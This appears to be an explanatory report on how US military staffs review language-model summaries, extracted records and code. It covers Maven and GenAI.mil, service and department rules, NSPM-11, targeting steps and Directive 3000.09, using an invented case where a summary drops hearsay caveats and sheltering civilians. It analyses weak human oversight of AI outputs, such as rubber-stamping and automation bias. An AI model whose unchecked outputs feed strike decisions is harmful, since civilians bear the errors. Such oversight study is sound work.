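# Human review of language-model outputs in military decision support: where it is required and how it fails

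## What a human review gate is and where language models sit in military staff work

Military staffs spend much of their day turning reports into other documents. Patrols, drone crews and allied units send in accounts of what they saw or heard. Analysts condense these accounts, enter the names and places in a database, and use it to write assessments for the people who plan operations. In the US armed forces, some of this work is now done by large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can write, summarise and extract information on request.

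The software around language models usually counts as a decision-support system, which gives people information or recommendations for a decision that they formally make. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, outlines an example used for targeting. The system merges intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks a target, asks the system for ways to strike it, and takes the options to a commander and a military lawyer. People make every formal decision in this sequence, but they work from a list that the software produced, so much depends on whether anyone checked it.

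A human review gate is a step that holds an output until a named person approves, corrects or rejects it.

### The four parts of a gate

In a hypothetical example, a brigade intelligence desk receives 400 field reports a day. An LLM summarizes each report and records its people, places and units in a table. Analysts write their assessments from the summaries and the table. The value of a review gate at this desk depends on what the reviewer sees, what the reviewer may do, how much time the reviewer has, and who answers for the result.

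To check a summary against its source, an analyst needs the field report next to it. With the summary alone, they can judge only whether it reads well and fits what they already believe. The power to reject a summary matters just as much. If the screen has an "accept" button but rejecting means phoning the shift leader, the analyst will seldom reject a summary, even though they are allowed to. The analyst also needs time, and one who did nothing else for a twelve-hour shift would have 108 seconds for each of the day's 400 reports.

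On the last part, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name a specific person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement in which AI helped generate the target. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists similar conditions for human judgment to carry weight: adequate information, sufficient time, a genuine veto and traceable records. Accountability depends on those records because, without a log of what was on the reviewer's screen, an investigator cannot tell a careless reviewer from a careful one whose software hid the problem. If any of the parts is missing, the review is likely to be a rubber stamp, meaning an approval without a check that could have led to rejection.

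Several weaker arrangements go by similar names. The most common is user responsibility, the rule that whoever uses a model's output must check it first. Olness (2026), in *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research*, a Pentagon briefing for technical staff, presents this rule as a "human-in-the-loop" mandate and holds the user fully accountable. Olness sensibly advises users to follow the model's citations, search the original document by hand, compare data summaries with the underlying figures, and get a colleague's review before changing a requirement. But "human in the loop" usually means that nothing happens until a person approves, and this advice doesn't prevent a busy user from skipping the checks and using the text anyway.

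Another form of review is sampling outputs after they have been sent. A supervisor who rereads 20 of yesterday's 400 summaries gets a useful rough estimate of how often the model errs, but too late to hold back any of the 400.

A human on the loop watches while the system acts and can stop it. At the desk, this would mean that summaries and table rows flow straight into the database while a watch officer follows the feed and pulls out anything odd. An output goes through unless the officer intervenes, whereas a gate holds it until someone approves it. A staff can slide from one arrangement to the other without changing a rule. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, describes how people move from decision-maker to supervisor as software filters and ranks the information before they see it and the pace of work leaves less time to think.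 The essay is an argument and reports no measurements, but the situation it describes is similar to that of an analyst with 108 seconds per report.

### How a model summarises a report and fills a table

An LLM generates text one word or part of a word at a time. Training on a very large body of text has set its parameters so that it can estimate which word or part of a word is likely to come next. To get a summary, the software sends the model the field report with an instruction such as "summarise this in two sentences for an intelligence officer". Each choice the model makes depends on the instruction, the report and the words it has already produced. The report strongly influences every choice, so the summary usually follows it, but no separate step compares the finished summary with the report unless someone builds one.

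Suppose report 217 of the day comes from a patrol near the village of Lower Dravno. The patrol saw two trucks at the mill. A villager told them that Captain Marek's company may have moved into the building last week, though he had not seen the soldiers himself. The report ends by mentioning two families sheltering in the mill's cellar. A model might summarize this as "Marek's company has moved into the mill at Lower Dravno; two trucks present." The summary is short and clear, but it omits the "may have", the fact that the claim is hearsay, and the families in the cellar.

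Entity extraction turns free text into structured records of people, places, units and events. The same model can do this if it is instructed to answer in fixed fields. It has to find each mention, including indirect ones such as "the captain's men", and decide what kind of thing the mention refers to, since "Marek" could be a man, a unit or a town. A person or a program then has to link the mention to the right existing record. The database may already hold two captains called Marek, for example, and there is another mill in Upper Dravno. A wrong link produces a normal-looking table row, with no awkward wording to alert a reviewer.

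Many systems add retrieval, in which the software searches a set of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Olness tells users that this restricts the model to the text of their uploaded documents. This slightly overstates the restriction, because the passages inform the answer but do not guarantee that it stays within them. The same briefing warns of invented text, omitted context and false correlations.

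### Maven Smart System and GenAI.mil

Two American platforms give large numbers of staff access to such models. The data company Palantir develops one of them, Maven Smart System, for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a map-based screen that combines drone video, satellite imagery, radar, signals intelligence and documents. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Users can select a target on the screen, compare the aircraft or weapons available to strike it, order the strike and watch the result.

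Much of the AI in Maven is computer vision. It draws a yellow box around a possible target in an image, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. CSIS calls this validation quick and straightforward, which is plausible for images because the analyst sees the box and the object inside it on the same screen. A reviewer can check a summary this way only if the designers display the field report beside it. CSIS also cites an exercise in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The comparison suggests much higher output per person, but it doesn't measure how many wrong labels the 20 people caught.

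Maven uses language models through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can analyse uploaded documents with a tool called Maven Threads. Agent Studio gives them assistants that can use their organisation's information and tools, and Maven Logic lets them build LLM functions without writing code. A unit could use Maven Logic to build a function like the invented desk's table-filling step.

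Accounts differ on how close the language model comes to the targeting decision. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), the model served as an interface that coordinated Maven's other modules and did not recommend targets directly. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS, described a larger role, saying that LLMs help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. Both accounts can be true, but the uses they describe need different kinds of review. An analyst can check a retrieved record against the database but has no single source against which to check an interpretation of the enemy's intent.

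The model behind Maven's language tools, originally Anthropic's Claude, has also changed. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over limits on Claude's use, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using it. Claude was still running on classified networks in early March. In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced it. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* lists Nvidia's Nemotron and models from xAI, OpenAI and Google among the successors. Analysts who review the outputs and know the mistakes one model tends to make may have to learn those of the next.

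Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave these figures at a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Officials say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), which would average 60 pages per user with 100,000 users. The Marine Corps has also replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, so some reports now originate in Maven.

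GenAI.mil is the general-purpose counterpart, a portal that opened in December 2025 and offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to service members, civilian staff and contractors. They use it to question documents, draft text and build agents, which are assistants that carry out a set sequence of steps. For example, a backup slide in Olness's briefing reproduces the prompt that started the work on it. Mazol said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that up to 2 million people used it each week (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*). A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the service, so the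 two officials must have counted different groups or one of them was imprecise. On either figure, more than half the workforce has tried it.

GenAI.mil handles controlled but unclassified material and its rules forbid classified data, so an intelligence desk could not use it for most of its reports today. That division is unlikely to last, since Mazol said the department would extend the newest models to its secret and top-secret networks, and in May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on classified systems.

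Language models appeal to military staffs because they save time. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon task force on generative AI, said that an agent for writing spot reports (short accounts of a single event) had cut the process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. If the invented desk saved as much time on each of its 400 daily reports, its work would fall from 133 hours a day to 10. A gate that required a person to spend five minutes reviewing each report would add back 33 hours a day.

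### Where a gate could stand

The information changes form five times between the patrol's report and an attack, and a commander could put a review gate at any of these points.

| Gate | What moves on | What the reviewer needs beside it | How report 217 could go wrong there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source to summary | The two-sentence summary | The field report | The hearsay and the families drop out |
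| Summary to record | A row in the table | The field report and existing records with similar names | The row puts the company at the mill in Upper Dravno |
| Record to assessment | A judgment about the enemy | The reports behind each row, and whether they are independent | One villager's guess becomes a known location |
| Assessment to target nomination | A proposal to strike the mill | The assessment, its sources, recent imagery and the no-strike list | The mill goes forward as a purely military site |
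| Nomination to strike | An order | The whole file, legal advice and current observation | A commander approves a strike without knowing about the cellar |

Public assurances mostly concern the last row. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, from March 2026: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This describes a gate between target nomination and strike, but doesn't specify who, if anyone, compared the summary with the field report.

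In the usual planning sequence, as Defense One describes it, a commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises on consequences, and planners turn the database into a war plan. The operations staff then issue orders to units. Several people examine each target along the way, but the weapons specialist, the lawyer and the planners all work from the same database. If the families in the cellar were never entered in it, all of these reviewers can work carefully and still miss the families. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore want operators to review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. The obvious objection is that every extra gate takes time from the same few people. An extra gate also adds little if its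 reviewer sees only what the previous reviewer passed on.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an analyst might read "may have moved" in a source report and still approve the model's wording, "has moved", because the model is nearly always right.

It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission means acting on a wrong output, as when the table places Marek's company in Upper Dravno, the analyst accepts the row, and a patrol goes to the wrong mill. An error of omission means missing something because the machine did not mention it, as when the summary leaves out the families and the analyst never opens the report that mentions them. Errors of omission are harder to notice because the output contains no false statement for the reviewer to see.

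Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is right or better than one's own judgment. For example, after the model confuses the two mills on Monday, an analyst might reject its correct location for a bridge on Tuesday and enter a wrong one from memory.

Two numbers help tell these tendencies apart. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches, and the override rate is the share of all outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects. Suppose 20 of the day's 400 summaries are wrong. One analyst changes 30 summaries, including 12 of the wrong ones. The override rate is 30 out of 400, or 7.5 per cent, and the detection rate is 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. Another analyst also changes 30, but only 3 of those were wrong. The override rate is still 7.5 per cent, but the detection rate is only 15 per cent. Software can log overrides,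 but to measure the detection rate somebody has to know which 20 summaries were wrong, either by rereading the sources or by planting the errors on purpose.

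## Rules for summaries, intelligence products, public statements and code

The US armed forces have no single rule on who must check a language model's output. A press release, a software patch and an intelligence summary produced by the same model can fall under three different documents. Some of these documents require a review step, while others leave the check to the person who wrote the prompt.

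How binding a rule is depends partly on its verb and the kind of document it appears in. In Pentagon documents, "shall", "must" and "will" impose a duty, "should" indicates advice and "may" indicates permission. Since 2021 the department has had six tenets for responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, but they appear in a memorandum. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, described them as "not a department instruction" in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

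The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the department's 300 or more AI projects. Four said that their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but the answers suggest that advice from the top of the department reaches project teams unevenly. KJZZ reported that the division that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

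### Public statements

The strictest review requirement applies to text that the Department of Defense publishes. Its instruction *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has been in force since 28 July 2025. Before staff use generative AI to write anything for public release, their organisation "will develop and implement a plan" for people to oversee and approve the outputs. The plan must identify the reviewers, but the instruction doesn't specify their rank or office, so each organisation chooses its own reviewers.

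"Will" in the instruction is better read as a requirement than as a loose statement of intent, because the instruction uses weaker verbs for weaker expectations. Staff "will provide notice" to readers when AI created content central to a product, but "should consider providing notice" when AI only edited the text. An organisation may replace the standard decision chart with its own if the new chart is no less restrictive.

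The instruction is less strict about what the reviewer checks. Its criteria "may include" whether the text attributes statements to the right person, whether its sources are authoritative, and whether newer sources have proved it wrong. An organisation could replace any of these with another test, but it must still verify the text, because staff may not release AI text unless someone can verify that it is appropriate for release. The file's metadata must also record how staff used AI and that someone reviewed the result. A later investigator could learn from this that a review took place, but not what the reviewer had on the screen.

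These rules apply only to public affairs material meant for release. For anything else a public affairs office produces with generative AI, the instruction calls for "a strong justification" that the output will help the office's mission. A press officer who has a model summarise forty news stories for the commander's morning briefing therefore needs a good reason to use the tool, but no one has to approve the summary.

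Parts of the armed forces have added their own rules. The Marine Corps requires human oversight of AI in its communication work and bars photorealistic AI images and video for the public, according to Semper Admin Portal's *AI Ethical Use*, a plain-language guide to the Corps' rules. This ban is stricter than the department's instruction, which allows AI illustrations with realistic elements if they carry a label and nobody could mistake them for photographs. In July 2026 the National Guard Bureau told its public affairs staff that they may use AI. NGAUS's *NGB Releases AI Guidance for Public Affairs* describes the Bureau's memo as a supplement to the department's guidance, so the department's requirements would still apply.

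A reviewer at this stage can follow the instruction fully and still approve a false statement. If the assessment of the hypothetical mill did not mention the families in the cellar, a press officer who checks the strike announcement against that assessment will find no error.

### Code

The rules for software come closest to the public affairs gate and include a review gate in the strict sense. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". Organisations "will implement a risk-based review", which must at least require a human to approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety.

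The instruction does not specify the approver's title. It holds developers and their teams "fully accountable" for code they generate with AI. Its AI provisions do not state whether the developer who prompted the model may also approve the code. An organisation that cannot or does not want to comply can request an exception.

Less critical code is less strictly protected. It "will" go through the same or similar review and security testing as code written by people, and it "must" be checked for vulnerabilities, logical errors and subtle bugs before it is added to a codebase. These provisions do not specify a human reviewer, so an automated scanner could presumably do much of the checking.

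Leroy Mrozowski, who leads software modernisation at the Navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren, said that teams there reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before production, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. Such a high override rate makes rubber-stamping unlikely there, but it doesn't show what share of faults reviewers catch, because nobody has counted the faults in the 30 per cent that got through. Code is also easier to check in one respect than summaries and other prose, because a developer can run it and see whether it fails.

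Accountability is harder to assign when several AI agents write, test and submit code together. The Department of War's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, guidance for its own software teams, describes "genuine uncertainty about where human accountability begins and ends". This is in some tension with the instruction's phrase "fully accountable".

One provision of the software instruction may matter more for summaries than its requirements for programmers. It requires organisations to set measurable performance benchmarks for every "AI-enabled capability", confirm before deployment that the software meets them, and keep monitoring it in use. The instruction covers national security systems, so this appears to include the tools that summarise reports and fill tables. Someone at the invented brigade desk would have to decide what error rate is acceptable and then measure the actual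 rate. Few staffs have such a figure today, and it would be very useful. But a benchmark applies to the tool's average performance and doesn't stop any individual output. A model with an error rate of 5 per cent could pass its benchmark and still give the desk's analysts 20 wrong summaries a day.

### Summaries, drafts and extracted records

No public department-wide instruction appears to require a comparable review for text that stays inside a headquarters. Guidance from the individual services places the duty to check mainly on the user.

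The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) states that because the tools invent facts, a thorough review "must" accompany their use, and that this review "may include" critical thinking by human experts. Read literally, this requires a review but makes human participation optional. That wording is in the background paragraph, and the guidance proper is a little firmer. Users "should distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", and they "should" label documents that contain AI text. They are responsible for the products and decisions they make with a tool's help.

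The same guidance covers one of the four parts of a working gate, the power to reject, in that owners of AI tools should make sure users can accept or refuse an output. It does not cover how much time the user gets or whether the source appears next to the summary, and the user is the only approver. It also discourages commands from banning the tools.

By its own terms, the guidance remains in effect until the Army supersedes it, rescinds it or incorporates it into a regulation. It is probably still in force, since no replacement seems to have appeared, but the chief information officer's staff are supposed to review it every year and may have revised it without much publicity. A later memorandum, the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), covers a different subject and does not change the 2024 guidance.

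The later memorandum is stricter than the earlier one. Under it, system owners "must" capture prompts, outputs, revisions and feedback, and manage them as potential official records. The Army must therefore keep a wrong summary but is only advised to check it. The records are still useful because they would let an investigator see what the model wrote and perhaps whether the user changed it. In Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025), Leonel Garciga, the chief information officer who signed both documents, said the federal government was "a little bit behind the curve" because it had not updated its laws and policies for language models. He added that suppliers such as Palantir were each building generative features into their products in a different way, which the Army was trying to bring into line through its contracts.

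The Marine Corps requires users to check outputs, whereas the Army only advises it. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a service-wide message from January, makes all personnel "responsible for critically evaluating and verifying any output" from GenAI.mil before they use it officially, and holds the user accountable for the results. In both services, however, the person who asked for the summary is also the one who checks it, and no second person has to approve it before it is passed on.

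A week after the Marine Corps message, the Navy Department ordered its organisations to move to GenAI.mil as their mandatory generative AI platform (ExecutiveGov, *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI*, 2026). The Department of War's January AI strategy (2026) includes a planned move to classified networks, which could extend these rules on user responsibility from routine paperwork to intelligence summaries.

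Commanders can go further than the service rules. The Pentagon's AI office told DefenseScoop that in its guidance it asks each part of the department to set up its own governance by documenting the risks of a use, deciding which are acceptable, justifying that choice, and planning how to reduce the rest. A brigade could follow this guidance either by requiring human review of every summary that feeds the target database or by recording that it accepts the risk of a wrong summary and why.

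Rules about what staff may enter into a model are much firmer than rules about its outputs. The Marine Corps does not allow personal or health information on GenAI.mil, and the Department of Defense lets public affairs staff enter non-public material only into systems with the right authorisation. ISOO, the federal office that oversees the handling of classified information, has issued a notice on how agencies should handle it when they use AI (ISOO, 2026). This emphasis is understandable, because security officers have decades of practice with leaks and a leak is a clear violation that someone can report. A summary that drops the words "may have", and so presents a possibility as a fact, breaks no security rule.

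Reports to Congress are unusual because they leave the department without passing through a press office. Pentagon officials have described with some pride how staff draft them with GenAI.mil. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said people had found the rules for using AI unclear, "so we just blew through that". According to TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can’*, the department expects workers to review the content before they submit it. This again makes the user responsible for checking the output, here in documents that legislators rely on.

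### What intelligence standards demand of a finished product

Intelligence analysts work under an older set of standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence reissued in 2015. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources and explain how uncertain their main judgments are. They must also separate what a source reported from what they assume or conclude themselves, and consider alternative explanations. These standards concern the product, so they also apply when a model wrote the first draft.

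An assessment that placed Captain Marek's company at the mill would not meet the directive unless it explained that the claim rests on one villager who had not seen the soldiers. An analyst who has read report 217 can easily add this, but one who has read only the model's summary, "Marek's company has moved into the mill", cannot know that it is needed. The finished product can then appear to meet the standard because it gives a source and a level of confidence, even though both are wrong.

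Whether the directive covers the summary itself is open to interpretation. It applies to analytic products, and agencies adapt it to each product's purpose and deadline. A two-sentence summary on an analyst's screen, or a row in a table of units, is more naturally seen as raw material for a product than as a product. On that reading, nobody has to test the summary against the standards. The directive still gives the analyst a strong reason to open the original report, since it is hard to describe a source's credibility without having read the source. But it sets no separate step to confirm that the analyst did so.

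The directive also does not name one approver for the whole intelligence community. Agencies have their own chains of editors and managers, and they grade finished products against the standards afterwards. This grading can improve future work but, like the brigade desk's sampling of the previous day's summaries, it comes too late to stop errors before the products are used.

CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that the agency plans to give analysts AI "coworkers" to help them draft and edit judgments and sort incoming material for human review. According to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026), Ellis said these tools will not do the thinking. Sorting is probably a greater worry than drafting because it is harder to supervise. Editors read the drafted document, but if a model ranks a report near the bottom of the pile, no analyst opens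 it, and applying a standard to the finished product cannot recover evidence its author never saw.

### The "machine-generated GEOINT" label

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the military and the intelligence agencies, sends some products to readers without any human review. It puts a border around them with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, called such a product "100 percent machine-generated" and suggested that no other US intelligence agency routinely used such a label.

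The label distinguishes products for which a machine interpreted the image from those for which a machine only handled distribution. A human analyst may have studied the image in the second case, but nobody has in the first. Software writes the label from information about the product, so readers are also trusting that this information is correct. The agency declined to publish the label's full wording.

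Whitworth argued for the label on the grounds that commanders, the defence secretary and the president should know what they are looking at, "so that they can assess and possibly ask additional questions". His argument has some merit, since the agency has far more imagery than its analysts can examine, and a product with an honest warning may be better than none. But the label leaves the checking to readers who may lack the specialist's image, tools and training. The sample wording in the department's public affairs notices, by contrast, states that staff have reviewed the AI content, whereas NGA's label marks products that have had no such review. Whether labels make readers more careful is an empirical question that belongs with the other design measures.

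Admiral Whitworth saw a role for human review as well as labels. He said a human may need to double-check the model for targeting, warning of attack and safe navigation. NGA likewise calls human oversight "essential" in an undated article about its plans for generative AI. The article includes no review procedure and doesn't identify an approver, so outsiders cannot tell which products a human would check.

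### NSPM-11 and the policy that was due in September

A presidential directive could close the gap around internal summaries, but the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 5 June, does not require a person to review an output before it informs a decision. It covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. These agencies "shall accelerate AI adoption", and they must test their AI and make sure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when necessary, which describes a human on the loop better than a required review before use.

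The passage in NSPM-11 that some summaries credit with making commanders accountable for AI covers only specific obligations. It forbids using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and requires respect for Americans' privacy and civil liberties. Commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met". These obligations don't cover an error such as a wrong village in a target database. A commander may well have to answer for that error under ordinary military responsibility, which predates NSPM-11.

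The memorandum also rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in 2024, and its "associated guidance". That guidance includes the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which put NSM-25 into practice and reserved extra safeguards for high-impact uses. Its principles called for AI systems to perform well enough for government staff to have "trust and confidence" in them. It also explicitly applied the law of war to force "informed by AI systems", which covers decision support as well as autonomous weapons. NSPM-11 has no equivalent phrase. The law of war still applies, but agencies have lost a text that explicitly connected it to decision-support software.

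Observers disagree about the direction of the change. EPIC, a Washington privacy group, accuses the memorandum's drafters of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum together with an executive order from the same week as a sign of "a more cautious, custodial stance". Both readings have some support, because the memorandum orders both faster adoption and more testing. The disagreement hardly matters for the review of individual outputs, which the memorandum leaves to later policy.

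The most important piece of that policy is a set of rules for governing AI in national security systems. The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems were to issue them by 3 September 2026, 90 days after the signature. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out the structure and cybersecurity role of the committee, which is an interagency body. No public report of the rules seems to have appeared by early December. They may be late, or the agencies may have them and have chosen not to publish them. A classified annex was due on the same day, and it too could contain review requirements that outsiders cannot see.

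NSPM-11 instructs that the policy should stay close to M-25-21, the budget office's 2025 memorandum on AI in the rest of government, and this is the best clue to what the policy might contain. The Department of Homeland Security already has a directive that draws on M-25-21 and covers the department's intelligence units and national security systems. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the directive requires human oversight when an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. The department's chief AI officer can waive this or any other requirement in the directive if the law and government-wide policy allow it.

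A similar military policy would probably not cover most summaries. The planner who nominates the mill would cite the assessment as the basis for the decision, and would be unlikely to think of the summary of report 217, three steps earlier. Homeland Security likewise bans arrests, searches and penalties based solely on AI output, but treats translation and transcription as support functions, so using them does not count as relying on AI alone. But an error in a translated or summarised sentence can decide a case or a strike.

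### Where the mandatory gates stand

The government is more likely to require a gate at points of release, where a mistake becomes public or breaks a working system, but it does not always do so. Public statements fit this pattern, and so does code if adding a change to a shared codebase counts as a release, though the explicit requirement for a human covers only critical functions. But NGA releases some products to senior readers with a warning and no gate, and for AI-drafted reports to Congress the department relies on its staff to check their own work.

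The public rules above better support the other half of the expectation, that rules seldom require gates for internal work. None of them obliges a second person to approve a summary or an extracted record before colleagues use it. Unit orders, agency procedures or classified policy may do so, and a brigade commander could order such a gate, but the public rules usually leave the choice to the commander. Targeting has its own doctrine and a directive on autonomous weapons, but the people who apply them work from records that reached them under the looser rules in the lower half of this table.

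| Output | Rule | Binding or optional | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Department of Defense public affairs instruction | Binding: a plan for approval "will" exist before use | The reviewer whom each organisation's plan identifies |
| Code for security- or safety-critical functions | Department of War software instruction | Binding: human approval, with exceptions on request | A human, with no title given |
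| Other AI-generated code | Department of War software instruction | Binding review and testing; a human reviewer is not explicitly required | None named |
| Finished intelligence assessment | Intelligence Community Directive 203 | Binding standards for content | Each agency's own editors and managers |
| Fully machine-generated imagery product | Label that Breaking Defense describes | Warning in place of a gate | None |
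| Public affairs material not for release | Department of Defense public affairs instruction | Binding need for a "strong justification"; no approval of the output | None |
| Marine Corps summary or draft from GenAI.mil | U.S. Marine Corps message | Binding duty to verify | The user |
| Army summary, draft or extracted record | U.S. Army guidance of 2024 | Advice: users "should" verify | The user |
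| Decision support in general | White House memorandum NSPM-11 | No review step | None |

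## Rules for targeting and the use of force

US forces have far more detailed procedures for approving a strike than for approving a summary. Joint doctrine and manuals from the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the strike procedures, and a 2016 manual on target development alone is 230 pages long. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes the manual's warning that a failure of "due diligence in target development" can have "negative strategic repercussions". Most target development takes place before a commander has heard of the target, and this is also the stage at which language models have the most text to process.

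### From a candidate target to a strike

A planned strike on the hypothetical mill at Lower Dravno would pass through target development, vetting, validation, a legal and collateral-damage review, and a commander's decision.

In target development, analysts turn a database entry into a proposed target. They establish what the place is, fix its coordinates, explain how it helps the enemy and write a short case for striking it. A language model may have produced the entry that puts Captain Marek's company at the mill, and it may also draft the case for the strike. If analysts ask it to search the records for places that fit the commander's priorities, its results influence which targets anyone considers.

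Vetting checks whether the intelligence behind the target is accurate. Intelligence analysts examine the target's identity, location and function, ideally without relying on the team that proposed it. Of all the steps, this comes closest to comparing a summary with its source, but its value depends on which documents the vetters open. If they go back to report 217, they will see that it relies on one villager's hearsay and mentions two families in the cellar. If they ask a model for everything the platform holds on the mill, they may get the faulty summary and an assessment based on it, and mistake the two for separate evidence.

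During validation, staff check whether the target serves the commander's objectives and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. They also compare the target with the no-strike list and a list of restricted targets. A model could draft this comparison or flag a matching name, but the no-strike list is unlikely to include a mill where families took shelter last week.

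Military lawyers advise on the attack but usually have no power to approve it. Specialists estimate the harm to civilians with a five-level collateral damage methodology. At the lower levels, they look for civilian buildings within reach of the weapon's effects and consider whether another weapon or fuse would spare them. At the highest level, they estimate casualties, partly from reference tables of how many people usually occupy a type of building by day and by night. These tables would probably count a mill as nearly empty at night. Only specific intelligence about the cellar would change the figure, and the model's summary omitted that intelligence.

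The commander, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated authority, then approves the target, rejects it or refers it upwards. The decision usually goes to a more senior officer if the casualty estimate is high or the target is politically sensitive. By this stage a model may have written the briefing and ranked the options for the strike. The aircrew must still identify the target before they fire, but they would see a mill with two trucks outside, which matches the description in the file.

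This sequence suits targets that a staff can plan for days ahead. For a target that appears suddenly and may move, the joint force uses a faster cycle (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), in which the same checks may take minutes. Army brigades and divisions use a different cycle (decide, detect, deliver, assess). Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* calls the integration of AI into this cycle "underdeveloped" in doctrine, so the hypothetical brigade desk would have little guidance.

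The target must pass review at several of these steps, but the machine outputs in its file are not approved separately. The public versions of the doctrine do not appear to require vetters to open the original source behind every summary.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known US policy on AI and force is the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

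The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. This makes some sense, since a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles cannot approve every defensive shot, while a staff planning to bomb a building has time to examine it. But the vagueness also means that an outsider can hardly ever show that a given level of judgment was inappropriate.

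Many people, including some officers, believe the directive requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, as saying in 2021 that a human had to authorise the engagement. It says Pelini was "simply wrong". The belief persisted after the 2023 revision. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

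US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target that an autonomous weapon engages. It defines these weapons as ones that select and engage targets without an operator's input, and it requires a review to approve each type. Three senior officials must agree before formal development starts, and three must agree again before forces receive the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships by intercepting sudden or massed attacks.

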